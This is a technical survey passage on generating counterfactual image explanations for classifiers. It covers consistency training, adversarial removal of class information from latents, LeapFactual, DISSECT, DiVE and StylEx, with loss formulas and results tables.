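De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues (2023) note in *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* that ordinary training does not prevent a conditional generative model from producing the same images whatever the condition. They also found, as Vercheval and Pižurica had, that a model may respond to the condition when generating new images but ignore it when editing existing ones. Their conditions were known attributes, such as a patient's age and sex, rather than a classifier's output, but a decoder can ignore either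 kind.

Their remedy is a second stage of training. The computer picks an attribute value at random, generates the corresponding counterfactual, and passes it to a predictor trained on real images. Training adjusts the generative model so that the predictor recovers the chosen value. A constraint keeps the model from fitting the real data worse than it did before this stage. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) describes the procedure as a fix for models that ignore their conditions, which had happened with some datasets.

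On brain scans, the extra stage raised the predictor's score for a requested sex from about 0.82 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues measured this with the same kind of predictor that guided the training, so the result mainly confirms that the training reached its target.

### Martinsson's definition

Martinsson describes the thesis's starting point as similar to Vercheval and Pižurica's method, but gives the classifier's output only to the decoder and uses a plain autoencoder instead of a variational one. A plain autoencoder has no random step, so the same image and requested output always give the same counterfactual.

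Disentanglement usually refers to a property of the latents. Martinsson defines functional disentanglement as the degree to which the conditional variable is "independent and interpretable" relative to the latents. In practice, this means whether changing the conditional variable has an interpretable effect on the decoded image that is independent of the latents.

Martinsson argues that full disentanglement isn't necessarily desirable in itself here. The method tries to move the information the classifier uses out of the latent space, and the user changes only the conditional variable, so the remaining latents can mix the other factors. This also avoids having to decide what counts as a single factor, which is partly subjective and has to be decided again for each kind of data.

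"Independent" can mean two things in this definition. It can mean that the latents contain no information about the conditional variable, which a probe can test. It can also mean that changing the conditional variable has the same effect whatever the latents are, which is closer to how Martinsson explains the definition. Taken literally, the second meaning is too strict for images. Adding a smile changes different pixels in different photographs because the mouth isn't always in the same place, so the effect has to depend on the latents that record the position of the face. A workable version would require only that a person would describe the change the same way each time, so the independence condition would depend on human judgement, as the interpretability condition already does.

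### Consistency training

If z already contains the information in y, a decoder trained only to reconstruct images can do so without using the conditional variable. Martinsson addresses this with consistency training, which adds examples in which the conditional variable does not match the image.

For each data point x, the procedure has two parts:

1. The classifier computes y = f(x) and the encoder computes z. The decoder produces g(z, y), and the reconstruction loss measures how far this is from x.
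2. The computer draws a requested output ỹ at random, with every possible output equally likely. The decoder produces g(z, ỹ), and the classifier computes its output for this new example. The consistency loss measures how far that output is from ỹ.

Training minimises the sum over all data points of

L_recon(x, g(z, y)) + L_cons(ỹ, f(g(z, ỹ))),

where both losses are squared errors. The classifier is frozen, which means that its internal numbers stay fixed while the encoder and decoder change. Otherwise training could reduce the consistency loss by altering the classifier, and the result would explain a different classifier from the one under study.

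A small calculation shows why the second part matters. Take a set of values with mean m and standard deviation s, and suppose that z contains both numbers and that f returns the mean exactly. The decoder could set the mean of its output to any blend

w · ỹ + (1 − w) · m.

During reconstruction the conditional variable equals m, so every value of w gives the correct result. The reconstruction loss is therefore the same for a decoder that follows the conditional variable (w = 1) and one that ignores it (w = 0). For a requested ỹ, however, the consistency loss is (1 − w)² (ỹ − m)², which is zero for every ỹ only when w = 1.

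The second part never compares g(z, ỹ) with a real example, because nobody has a photograph of the same person with the requested output. Any change that moves the classifier's output to ỹ therefore satisfies it, even an unrealistic one. Singla and colleagues guard against unrealistic changes with the discriminator and the reversal term. The thesis's basic method has neither, and in its chest X-ray experiment the decoder learned adversarial patterns.

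Martinsson presents consistency training as new, to the author's knowledge, but the central idea is older. The KL term in Progressive Exaggeration also compares a requested output with a fixed classifier's response to the generated image. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues likewise trained on randomly chosen conditions and checked the results with a predictor. The thesis cites neither. Martinsson also mentions the advantage of producing a counterfactual in a single pass, which *Conditional Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) does too. The thesis's own contributions are the definition and a direct test of what consistency training does on data with known structure.

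### A test with known factors

Martinsson tested the method on the sorted sets of 400 values described earlier, using a model that predicts the mean. Each dataset contained 3,000 sets drawn from normal distributions, with means chosen evenly from −5 to 5 and variances from 0 to 2. The model returned a number instead of a class, but the method works the same way for both. A good explanation should show all the values in a set shifting up or down together while their spread stays the same.

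Martinsson repeated the experiment on 20 such datasets. For each, he trained one conditional autoencoder for reconstruction only and another with consistency training. The averages were as follows.

| Measure on test data | Reconstruction only | With consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction loss | 0.00222 | 0.00216 |
| Consistency loss | 0.297 | 0.00008 |
| Consistency R² (requested against actual output) | 0.965 | 0.99999 |
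| Average R² between a single latent and the model's output | 0.540 | 0.026 |
| Probe's R² for the model's output, from all latents | 0.986 | 0.140 |

Consistency training didn't make reconstruction worse. An autoencoder with no conditional variable had a higher loss (0.0045), perhaps because it had to learn the mean.

The most surprising results came from the autoencoder trained only to reconstruct. Its latents contained almost everything about the mean, so the decoder did not need the conditional variable, yet its output mostly matched the requested values. A probe alone would therefore have been misleading about how much control the conditional variable had. In the blending calculation, a consistency R² of 0.965 corresponds to a w of about 0.87. The standard deviation of the consistency loss across the 20 datasets was about twice its average, so a few bad runs probably account for most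 of the loss.

The rise to 0.99999 mostly shows that training optimised its objective, since consistency was part of the loss. The fall in the probe's R² is better evidence of separation because no term in the loss penalises z for containing information about the output. Consistency training only makes that information useless to the decoder, and the encoder then tends to store less of it. The effect varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.179 around the average of 0.140, so the latents in some runs must have kept a good deal of this information.

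Martinsson also shifted the requested mean in steps of 0.5 and plotted the generated values as curves. Both decoders moved the curve by about the right amount, but the one with consistency training preserved its shape better. This experiment comes closest to testing the definition, because the plots show both what changed and what stayed the same.

The constructed data made success easier than it would be with photographs. Means and variances were independent, so every combination of a spread and a requested mean resembled something in the training data. If z holds only the spread, the reconstruction loss has already trained the decoder to produce each combination. If nearly all red images in a collection were circles, the decoder would be trained on very few red squares, and the reconstruction loss would do little to shape its output when a user requested "red" for a square.

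### Limits of the method

The thesis gives no quantitative measure of functional disentanglement, and Martinsson judges it mostly by looking at the decoded examples. An appendix reports standard disentanglement scores and a test of identifiability, but neither measures functional disentanglement. Martinsson proposes consistency as a partial substitute, arguing that a decoder can't produce the requested classifier outputs without using the conditional variable. This argument is reasonable but limited, because a decoder could obtain the same output by adding fluid to the lungs in one X-ray and changing the contrast in another. Consistency would be perfect, although the variable's effect would depend heavily on the latents and might make no sense to a doctor.

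Martinsson tested only models that output a single number. A classifier with ten classes would need several conditional values, which could lengthen training and make it harder for the decoder to learn what each value should change. Both models were also trained specially for the thesis, so the method has not yet been tested on a classifier that someone else built for another purpose.

The thesis lists as a limitation that the model must be differentiable, because consistency training has to pass gradients through it to reach the decoder. This is more exact than the thesis's description of the method as requiring no access to the model's internals. Progressive Exaggeration also requires a differentiable model, while Vercheval and Pižurica's method can do without gradients because it uses only stored probabilities.

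Martinsson didn't have time to compare the method with any other way of explaining a classifier. The results show that consistency training improves one autoencoder on simple data, but they don't show whether it separates information better than the alternatives. One alternative, which Martinsson mentions but doesn't test, splits the latents into a group tied to the label and a group for everything else.

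## Keeping information about the output out of the remaining latents

A split between relevant and remaining latents can also be judged statistically. By this standard, the separation is complete only when the remaining latents z contain no information about the class or the classifier's output, so that the mutual information I(z; y) is zero. Any information about the output in z counts as a failure, even if the decoder doesn't use it.

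The argument for such a strict standard is that a decoder may fail on pairs of z and output y unlike those it saw in training. To make a counterfactual, the user keeps z from one image and combines it with a new output. If z and y are independent, the new pairs are as typical of the training data as the original ones, and the decoder has learned to handle them. If z reveals the output, the two conflict, as when z contains "red" and the user requests "blue". The decoder may then rebuild the old class from z, because training on reconstruction alone never required it to resolve such a conflict.

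### An adversary that predicts the label

Klys, Snell and Zemel (2018), in *Learning Latent Subspaces in Variational Autoencoders*, built this requirement into the conditional subspace variational autoencoder. The model sets aside a few relevant latents α for each yes-or-no label, such as "wears glasses" (two per label in their experiments). The prior for these latents depends on the label, with faces without glasses clustered tightly at zero and faces with glasses spread around a point some distance away. Two latents can represent different kinds of glasses, which a single yes-or-no value cannot. After training, a user can keep a face's remaining latents z fixed and change α to give the face different rims or sunglasses.

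So far, nothing prevents z from recording the glasses as well. Klys and colleagues therefore added an adversary, a second network that predicts the label from z. Training has two parts that pull against each other:

1. The adversary's numbers change so that it predicts the label from z more accurately.
2. The encoder's numbers change so that the adversary becomes less certain, while the decoder still has to rebuild the image from α and z together.

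The second part reduces the mutual information between z and the label by raising H(y | z), the uncertainty about the label that remains once z is known. H(y | z) can't be computed exactly for a neural network, so the method uses the uncertainty of the adversary's prediction instead. If the adversary predicts a 90% chance that a face has glasses, the uncertainty is 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit at 50%.

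An uncertain adversary is as ambiguous as a low probe score, since it may simply be too weak to find what z contains.

Klys and colleagues tested control over the attributes by changing them in test images and running a separate classifier on the results. For facial hair, the classifier assigned the requested label to 88.9% of images from an ordinary conditional autoencoder. Adding only an adversary gave 88.0%, while the full model, with both the adversary and the extra latents, reached 97.8%. Glasses and facial expressions showed the same pattern. Removing information from z did not improve control by itself, so the gain must have come from the extra latents or from the combination.

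### When the adversary removes too much

An encoder can also satisfy an adversary by discarding information that has little to do with the label. Slavutsky, Beker and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations*, found this with 13,999 immune cells from eight lupus patients. Just under half the cells had received interferon-beta, a signalling protein that changes which genes are active. Ideally, α would record the treatment and z the type of cell. The researchers grouped the cells by their latents and scored how well the groups matched the known treatments and cell types, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect agreement).

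| Model | z and treatment (should be low) | z and cell type (should be high) |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional subspace autoencoder, no adversary | 0.187 | 0.702 |
| Conditional subspace autoencoder, with adversary | 0.002 | 0.406 |
| DisCoVR | 0.002 | 0.688 |

The adversary removed not only the treatment information from z but also much of the cell type information. A similar loss would damage a counterfactual, since the decoder would have to make up details that z no longer held.

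DisCoVR (also spelled DISCoVeR), the method that Slavutsky and colleagues propose, counters this by reconstructing each input twice, once from z alone and once from z and α together. The first reconstruction forces z to keep whatever the conditions share. Writing r for the adversary, the objective is

average of [ log p(x | z) + log p(x | z, α) − log r(y | z) ] − penalties for departing from the priors.

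The term −log r(y | z) is the adversary's error. It is 1 bit when the adversary gives the true label a probability of 0.5, and 0.15 bits when that probability is 0.9. Training adjusts the encoders and decoders to maximise the whole expression and adjusts the adversary to minimise it, so this is a max-min problem.

Slavutsky and colleagues prove that the problem has a single equilibrium, but the proof assumes that mixing two permitted latent distributions gives another permitted one. The bell curves in their implementation don't meet this condition, because a mixture of two bell curves can have two peaks. Some class information can also remain in z at equilibrium. It helps to rebuild x from z alone, so the first term favors keeping it in z while the adversary penalizes it.

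The implementation also weakens the adversary by using a simple logistic regression that takes the first reconstruction as input instead of z. This made training more stable. However, the adversary does not penalise class information in z that the first decoder leaves unused, and the second decoder could still use it.

On photographs of faces with and without glasses, the estimated information shared by the two groups of latents was 0.030 for DisCoVR and 0.079 for the conditional subspace autoencoder. The autoencoder scored 0.048 without its adversary, so the adversary didn't help on these images. When DisCoVR rebuilt the images from z alone, every face had faint glasses. This is expected if z has no information about whether someone wears glasses, because the decoder can then only produce something between glasses and no glasses.

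### True labels and classifier outputs

Both of these models learn from labels that describe the data, so their relevant latents don't show what any particular classifier responds to. A classifier might rely on a hospital's printed marker that is unrelated to disease in the X-rays used for the explanation. A model trained on true diagnoses would then put the marker in z, and changing α would never reveal the classifier's mistake. If the model were trained on the classifier's outputs instead, the marker would belong in α.

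The distinction is easy to lose in work on recourse, which means advice on how to get a better decision from an automated system. Downs, Chu and colleagues (2020), in *CRUDS*, produced such advice with a conditional subspace autoencoder in four steps:

1. Train the autoencoder on a labelled dataset, so that α holds what predicts the label.
2. Encode the applicant, keep z, and draw many new values of α from the prior for the favourable label. Decode each one.
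3. Discard results that break known constraints, such as a fall in age, or that the applicant rules out.
4. Summarise the rest with a decision tree, which gives short rules such as "increase savings and improve credit history".

Downs and colleagues compared CRUDS with REVISE, which adjusts the latents of an ordinary variational autoencoder step by step until the classifier changes its decision. REVISE can get stuck. On artificial C-shaped data, it moved towards the decision boundary but reached the end of the curve before the decision changed. CRUDS avoids this by drawing new values of α directly. On a credit default dataset, CRUDS scored 100% for meeting six common-sense constraints, compared with 69% for REVISE, though its recommendations tended to involve somewhat larger changes.

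CRUDS needs no access to the classifier, which Downs and colleagues count as an advantage because outsiders often can't get that access. But this means the labels determine what the advice explains. If the labels record a lender's past decisions, α describes those decisions. If they record who later defaulted, α describes default, and a rejected applicant could follow the advice and still be rejected by the lender's model. In the experiments, however, the classifier accepted all the recommended changes on every dataset but one.

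The exception was a simulation in which a hidden credit score raised the chance of a loan and lowered savings. More savings helped applicants but appeared to hurt them in the data. CRUDS gave nonsensical recommendations, and fewer of them changed the decision. Keeping the label out of z does not protect against an unrecorded common cause.

Adapting a label-based model to explain a classifier can be as simple as replacing the labels with the classifier's predictions. Ghandeharioun and colleagues did this for the conditional subspace autoencoder. In *Counterfactual Explanation for Regression via Disentanglement in Latent Space*, Zhao, Broelemann and Kasneci (2023) did the same for models that predict a number, such as a price.

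Their adversary predicts the model's output from z, and the decoder receives z and that output. A discriminator checks that the results look real. Training minimises

reconstruction error − 0.5 × adversary's error − weight × discriminator's error,

while the adversary and the discriminator each learn to reduce their own error. To produce a counterfactual, the computer keeps z and moves the requested output in steps from the original value towards the target. It decodes each step and runs the model under study on the result, stopping when the prediction is close enough to the target. The method needs only the model's predictions, not its gradients.

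Zhao and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits rotated by up to 45 degrees, with a model that estimated the angle. The method's counterfactuals reached the requested angle 90.3% of the time, compared with 84.2% for the best of three other methods. Each counterfactual took 0.04 seconds, compared with at least 1.8 seconds with the other methods. Two of the other methods were designed for classifiers, so the researchers divided the angles into 20 classes for them.

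On used-car data, the adversary ended up outputting roughly the average predicted price for every car, as expected if z contains no information about price. Even so, 10.5% of the counterfactuals missed the requested price. The loss, unlike the one in Martinsson's consistency training, has no term that penalizes the decoder for missing the requested output.

*Interpretable and Efficient Counterfactual Generation with Disentangled Variational Autoencoders* (Barbera and Passerini) takes a third approach and builds the classifier into the generative model. The classifier assigns an image to a class based on how close its α is to each class centre. The method applies the same rule to z and penalises any prediction that favours one class over another, so it doesn't need a separate adversary. But the penalty covers only the distances to the class centres. Ten centres span at most nine dimensions,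 so in a larger space z could still record the class in a direction that leaves those distances equal. The method can explain only its own classifier, which it trains on true labels, and not an existing one.

| Method | Training uses | Changing α or the requested output explains |
|---|---|---|
| Klys and colleagues | True labels | The data |
| Slavutsky and colleagues | Known experimental conditions | The data |
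| Downs and colleagues | Labels in a dataset | The data, or past decisions if the labels record them |
| Barbera and Passerini | True labels | The classifier inside the model |
| Ghandeharioun and colleagues, adapted autoencoder | Classifier's predictions | The classifier |
| Zhao and colleagues | Model's predictions | The model that predicts the number |
| Cao and colleagues | Classifier's predictions | The classifier |

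### LeapFactual: removing the class with a flow

Cao and colleagues remove class information from the remaining latents without an adversary. They want to change an image's class-related features while keeping its residual ones, such as handwriting, and they criticize both of the usual kinds of generator.

An unconditional generator mixes features that affect the classifier's output with features that don't. Searching its latents for a counterfactual relies on gradients, which can nearly vanish when the target class is far away. The search also usually stops just past the classifier's boundary, where an image classified as a 6 may hardly look like one. A conditional generator keeps the class separate, but it has no continuous path between classes, so the user can't move a counterfactual gradually towards the boundary.

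LeapFactual connects the two kinds of latent space with conditional flow matching, which trains a network to move points from one distribution to another. Let z₁ be the ordinary latents of an encoded image, c the class that the classifier predicts for it, and z₀ a random draw from a standard bell curve. The computer picks a time t between 0 and 1 and computes a point on the line between them,

zₜ = (1 − t) · z₀ + t · z₁.

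A network v takes zₜ, t and c as input and is trained to minimise the squared difference between its output and z₁ − z₀, the direction of travel from z₀ to z₁. After training, following v forwards turns random points into latents typical of class c, and following it backwards turns an image's latents into a residual code.

To change an 8 into a 3, LeapFactual runs the flow backwards with the class set to "8", which removes the class information, and then forwards with the class set to "3". It does this in many small steps, each going only part of the way, and checks the predicted class after each one, because a full pass would replace all the class-related features at once. An optional second stage, called injection, makes the forward steps larger than the backward ones, which pushes the image further into the new class.

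If the network learns the flow perfectly, the residual codes have the same normal distribution for every class, so they contain no information about the predicted class. An adversary only approximates this independence. The codes may still contain information about the classifier's confidence, because the network receives only the class.

Independence doesn't guarantee that the handwriting stays the same when the class changes, either. Suppose the residual code records how far a 3 leans to the right and how far an 8 leans to the left. If both digits lean each way equally often, the code is independent of the class, but changing an 8 into a 3 reverses its slant. Independence makes the new combinations of class and code similar to those the decoder was trained on, but something else has to ensure that a code has the same meaning in every class.

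Cao and colleagues measured how well handwriting was preserved on Morpho-MNIST, a version of the MNIST digits with tools for measuring their shape. The table shows changes relative to the reconstructed original.

| Method | Requested class reached | Change in area | Change in stroke thickness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search in an unconditional generator | 82.8% | 0.248 | 0.172 |
| Conditional autoencoder | 94.2% | 0.256 | 0.086 |
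| LeapFactual | 98.7% | 0.167 | 0.081 |
| LeapFactual with injection | 99.1% | 0.230 | 0.090 |

LeapFactual is clearly better than the conditional autoencoder at reaching the target class, but only slightly better at preserving stroke thickness. Stroke thickness is a better measure of residual features than area, since a digit's area may have to change with its class. The comparison also slightly favours LeapFactual, because it learned from the classifier's predictions while the conditional autoencoder learned from the true digit labels. This probably made little difference, since the classifier was right 96.6% of the time.

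LeapFactual needs only labels, not gradients, so the "classifier" could be a person. In a test with photographs of faces, a general image model took the place of a person judging who was smiling. The counterfactuals had the requested label in 95.7% of cases after ten steps and 99.3% after twenty. The objection that conditional generators need retraining for every classifier partly applies to LeapFactual too, because its flow depends on the predicted classes. The user can keep the image generator but has to train a new flow, which took about 80 seconds for the digits and 22 hours for the faces.

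An experiment with galaxy images shows a tension in the method's goals. Cao and colleagues trained a weak classifier on 20% of the images and a stronger one on all of them. The weak classifier gave 98% of the ordinary counterfactuals the requested class, but the stronger one agreed on only 47%. With injection, agreement rose to 82%. They call these counterfactuals "reliable", and adding them to the weak classifier's training data raised its accuracy from 81.1% to 82.4%. But the ordinary counterfactuals may be more useful for learning what the weak classifier responds to, because they show changes that get the requested class from it but not from the stronger classifier.

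### When z looks right overall but still reveals the class

Many generative models have neither an adversary nor a flow for each class, and only require z to follow a standard bell curve across all images. Bach, Nguyen Hong and Do (2026) prove in *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* that this requirement doesn't guarantee that z is free of information about the class. For example, if half the images are red and half are blue, an encoder can give every red image a positive z and every blue image a negative one. The z values can still follow the bell curve exactly, even though the sign of z reveals each image's colour.

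Their main example is a model with a content code for the class (α here) and a style code for everything else (z). When they grouped handwritten digits by content code, the groups matched the true digits with 99.15% accuracy, and the reconstructions were almost indistinguishable from the originals. They then combined content codes for a chosen digit with random style codes. A separate classifier recognised the chosen digit in only 16% of the resulting images, compared with 10% for guessing. Most of the images were legible digits of the wrong class.

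The usual checks missed the problem because neither combines codes from different images. Grouping uses only the content code, and reconstruction uses two codes from the same image, which always agree. A probe identified the digit from the style code 100% of the time. To test whether the decoder used this information, the researchers combined the content code from an image of one digit with the style code from an image of another. In 96.5% of cases, the decoded image showed the digit from the style image.

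One objection is that such pairs are unlike anything in the training data, so we should expect odd results. Bach and colleagues tested this by gradually blending a style code from the same digit into one from a different digit. The output changed to the other digit about 38% of the way along, well before the pairs were as unusual as a full swap. They accept that this doesn't completely answer the objection. The objection hardly matters for counterfactuals, because the user is asking the decoder to handle unusual pairs.

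Bach and colleagues propose an audit based on an exact formula for the mismatch between the codes of real images and codes drawn separately. In the notation used here, it is

KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) + I(z; y) + average KL(q(α | y) ‖ p(α | y)) + I(α; z | y),

where q describes the encoded images and p the priors. All four terms have to be zero for the combinations to match, and the audit estimates each one:

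1. Does z follow its prior overall? This is the usual check.
2. Does z reveal the class? A probe and the distances between class averages give an indication.
3. Does α follow its prior within each class?
4. Are α and z independent within each class? The auditor shuffles z among images of the same class and compares the shuffled pairs with the real ones.

The fourth term covers a problem that a probe for the class can't detect. If α and z both encode the stroke thickness of a 3, z contains no information about which digit it is, but a new α can still conflict with z. The audit ends with the swap test because a decoder may not use information that a probe can find. The audit needs labels only for the test images, and an audit of an explanation would use the classifier's outputs in place of those labels.

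The remedies were only partly successful. Matching z to the bell curve separately for each class cut the probe's accuracy from 100% to 42.6% and raised the share of correct digits from 16% to 66%. An adversary cut the probe's accuracy to 21%. Neither remedy noticeably reduced the dependence within classes. Most of these results come from a single training run each, so small differences between remedies mean little.

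A simpler fix leaves the model unchanged and draws the style code, z, from a distribution fitted to the chosen class. This raised the share of correct digits to 97%, but reached only 41% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Using style codes from real images of the chosen class raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 88%. Neither version helps with counterfactuals, because both replace the original image's z, which a counterfactual has to keep.

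## One latent for each reason behind a decision

Ghandeharioun and colleagues object to using a single control, and give the example of a network trained to spot melanoma. The network might respond to a lesion's jagged border, its uneven colour, and the ink marks that surgeons draw on the skin. If darkening the lesion is enough to change the output, a generator can learn to do only that and never draw any ink. A doctor who saw only the darker lesions would conclude that the classifier was sound.

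If the generator changed everything at once, the doctor would see the ink but couldn't tell whether it mattered. On this view, an explanation should separate what the classifier uses from everything else, and also separate the classifier's reasons from one another. The joint influence measure of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues allows several relevant latents, but its value doesn't depend on how the reasons are divided among them.

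### DISSECT: several controls and a network that tells them apart

DISSECT, the method of Ghandeharioun and colleagues, builds on Progressive Exaggeration. Besides the requested classifier output ỹ, its generator receives a number k that selects one of K controls. The decoder computes g(z, ỹ, k), where z encodes the whole input image. Each control should be able to move the classifier's output from 0 to 1 by changing something different in the picture.

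Nothing in Progressive Exaggeration would make the controls differ, so DISSECT adds a network called the concept disentangler, R. It receives an image before and after a change and predicts which control made the change. Training R requires no human labels, because the control used for each change is already known.

Write x′ for the changed image and x″ for the result of changing it back with the same control. The generator's training minimises

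adversarial term + CE(ỹ, f(x′)) + 100 · |x − g(z, y, k)| + 100 · |x − x″| + λᵣ · [ −log R(k | x, x′) − log R(k | x′, x″) ].

The first four terms have the same roles as in Progressive Exaggeration. CE is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the classifier gives the changed image the requested probability.

The last term separates the controls. Suppose there are two controls and both add ink. R can do no better than chance, so it gives the correct control a probability of 0.5, and each logarithm contributes 0.69. If one control adds ink and the other darkens the lesion, R can learn to give the correct control a probability of 0.95, and the contribution falls to 0.05. The generator and R reduce the same loss, unlike the adversary of Klys and colleagues, which works against the encoder.

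Ghandeharioun and colleagues evaluate explanations by five criteria:

- Importance is how well the classifier's output follows the requested output.
- Realism is how closely the generated images resemble real ones. One test trains a new classifier to tell them apart, and 50% accuracy means that it can't.
- Distinctness is how well a new classifier, trained after the generator is finished, can tell which control made a change.
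- Substitutability is how accurately a classifier trained only on generated images performs on real ones. A low score suggests that the generated images have lost relevant information.
- Stability is how little the counterfactual changes when someone adds random noise to the input.

### What DISSECT found on three datasets

The first dataset, 3D Shapes, contains 480,000 computer-drawn scenes. The researchers trained a classifier to accept a scene if the object was red or the floor was cyan, so they knew the two reasons behind its decisions. The second, SynthDerm, contains about 2,600 artificial skin images. A lesion counts as melanoma if it is asymmetrical, jagged, multicoloured or large, and melanomas have surgical markings more often than benign lesions do. The third consists of celebrity photographs, chosen so that every smiling person had blond hair or a fringe and no unsmiling person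 had either.

The most useful comparison is with the same model without the disentangler. That model has the same number of controls but no term that makes them differ. In the table, distinctness is the share of changes that the new classifier attributed to the correct control. Lower values are better only in the last column.

| Dataset and model | Requested class obtained | Distinctness | Substitutability (accuracy) | Change in image after adding noise |
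|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes, no disentangler | 99.7% | 30.3% | 91.0% | 0.128 |
| 3D Shapes, DISSECT | 98.7% | 100% | 100% | 0.102 |
| SynthDerm, no disentangler | 95.3% | 0.7% | 74.3% | 0.239 |
| SynthDerm, DISSECT | 97.8% | 74.6% | 81.0% | 0.338 |
| Faces, no disentangler | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.8% | 0.446 |
| Faces, DISSECT | 99.2% | 96.1% | 91.9% | 0.567 |

Without the disentangler, both controls for 3D Shapes learned the same change. With it, one turned the floor cyan and the other turned the object red. On faces, one control mainly made hair blond and the other added a fringe, exposing both biases the researchers had planted. The disentangler made the controls more distinct with almost no loss of importance, but the counterfactuals were less stable on two of the three datasets. The skin counterfactuals were also slightly less realistic, with a Fréchet inception distance of 27.5, compared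 with 24.3 without the disentangler.

The skin images were the hardest test, with five controls. Four came to represent colour, diameter, asymmetry and border. The fifth changed surgical markings and colour together, so the separation was incomplete. A user would have discovered that the classifier relied on the markings, but might have been unsure how much of the effect was due to colour.

Methods based on variational autoencoders did much worse. The conditional subspace autoencoder, trained on the classifier's predictions for the face photographs, produced the requested class only about half the time. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also added a term to several autoencoders designed for disentanglement, to make a few chosen latents influence the classifier. They tried many versions of the term, but the other latents tended to influence the classifier too. One of these models scored 100% for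 distinctness on 3D Shapes, meaning that its latents changed clearly different things, but its counterfactuals never produced the positive class.

In all three experiments, the number of controls matched the number of reasons the researchers had built in. Someone with an unfamiliar classifier doesn't know how many reasons it uses. Ghandeharioun and colleagues let the user choose the number of controls and suggest ranking them by importance, so that people can ignore the weaker ones.

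### DiVE: looking past the obvious reason

A counterfactual for a smile classifier usually shows a smile first. Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues, in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, call this trivial because a developer looking for faults already expects the classifier to respond to smiles. They want counterfactuals that reveal unexpected reasons for its decisions, such as hair colour or sunglasses.

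Their method, DiVE, first trains a variational autoencoder of a kind designed for disentanglement, without involving the classifier. This means that one generative model can serve for several classifiers. The weights then stay fixed, and the computer searches for several changes ε₁, ε₂ and so on to an image's latents. Each changed set of latents decodes to an image xᵢ′. The search uses the classifier's gradients to minimise

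Σᵢ CE(ỹ, f(xᵢ′)) + λ · Σᵢ ( |x − xᵢ′| + γ · |εᵢ| ) + μ · √( Σ cos²(εᵢ, εⱼ) ),

where the last sum runs over all pairs of different changes. The first part asks for the requested output. The second keeps each counterfactual close to the original and favours changing few latents. The third is the diversity loss, which depends on the angle between the changes. For two changes in the same direction the square root is about 1.41, and for two perpendicular changes it is 0.

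Perpendicular changes can still have the same meaning. If the autoencoder uses three latents to describe a smile, DiVE can return three perpendicular ways of adding one. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore estimate how strongly each latent influences the classifier, using the Fisher information matrix

F = average of ∇ ln p(y | z) · ∇ ln p(y | z)ᵀ,

where z stands for all the latents and ∇ for the rate of change with respect to each of them. To see what this measures, take a classifier with two classes whose probability p is an S-shaped (logistic) function of w₁z₁ + w₂z₂. The diagonal entry for latent j is then the average of p(1 − p), multiplied by wⱼ². A latent with twice the weight gets four times the score.

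One version of DiVE sorts the latents by this score and splits the list into one part per explanation. Each explanation can change only the latents in its own part. The latents for smiling should mostly fall into the first part, so the other explanations have to change the output in some other way. But the ranking may scatter the smiling latents across several parts. Another version therefore uses the whole matrix to group latents that affect the output together, and gives each explanation one group.

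The researchers measured success with a second network, trained on a much larger set of faces, as a stand-in for human judgement. A counterfactual counted as non-trivial if it changed the classifier's output to one that differed from the second network's. The results below are for a classifier of young and old faces, and compare the method with xGEM, which also searches the latents but for a single explanation.

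| Method | Non-trivial counterfactuals | Facial attributes changed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive Exaggeration | 5.1% | 3.74 |
| xGEM with a similar autoencoder | 18.6% | 6.92 |
| xGEM with DiVE's autoencoder | 34.6% | 6.70 |
| DiVE | 43.5% | 4.81 |
| DiVE, latents sorted by influence | 43.0% | 4.82 |
| DiVE, latents grouped | 51.1% | 4.58 |

Switching xGEM to the more disentangled autoencoder nearly doubled its score, which supports the idea that separate latents help find separate reasons. Sorting the latents by influence made no difference here, although it helped in a test with a smile classifier.

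Progressive Exaggeration's low score isn't necessarily a fault. If an age classifier mainly responds to signs of age, a faithful explanation should show faces getting older. DiVE's score rewards finding the classifier's mistakes, a narrower aim than showing what the classifier uses. Disagreement between the two networks can also come from a change too subtle for a person to recognise as a reason.

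Rodríguez and colleagues also repeated Singla and colleagues' test with a smile classifier trained on photographs in which only men smiled. They added an estimate of how often the apparent gender should change if the explanations reflected the classifier's full bias.

| Requested output | Progressive Exaggeration | DiVE | Estimated true bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 12% | 22% | 75% |
| Not smiling | 35% | 36% | 67% |

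DiVE came closer, even though its autoencoder hadn't been trained on the biased photographs. But both methods showed a much smaller bias than the classifier had, so a user who relied on the counterfactuals would have underestimated the problem.

DiVE can also work when the generative model has never seen the kind of image it has to explain. In a test with printed letters, the researchers trained the autoencoder on one part of the alphabet and the classifier on another, with particular fonts tied to particular letters. The search still found counterfactuals that exposed the classifier's reliance on fonts.

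### StylEx: searching a generator's style coordinates

DiVE's autoencoder is trained without the classifier, so it may not represent the details that the classifier uses. In *Explaining in Style*, Lang and colleagues (2021) addressed this by training the generator and then searching it. Their method, StylEx, uses StyleGAN2, an image generator controlled by a long list of numbers called style coordinates. Earlier researchers had found that a single coordinate often controls a single visible feature.

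An encoder turns the image into latents, and StylEx adds the classifier's output to them before computing the style coordinates. Besides the usual terms for realism and reconstruction, the training loss includes

KL( f(x′) ‖ f(x) ),

where x′ is the reconstructed image. This penalises a reconstruction that the classifier treats differently from the original. A generator trained on photographs of retinas might otherwise leave out the small spots that indicate disease, since they make up very little of the picture.

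After training, a procedure called AttFind looks for the coordinates that matter. For a class such as "cat", it works like this:

1. Take a set of images that the classifier labels "cat". Change each style coordinate of each image, once upwards and once downwards, and record how far the classifier's score for "cat" falls.
2. Select the coordinate and direction with the largest average fall.
3. Remove the images for which that change had a large enough effect, since this coordinate already explains them.
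4. Repeat with the remaining images until none are left or the list is long enough.

The third step helps with reasons that apply to only some images, which a strong and common reason could otherwise crowd out. The user can also run a search on a single image, adding one coordinate at a time until the classifier's output changes. For one diseased leaf, three changes each had a small effect but together reversed the decision.

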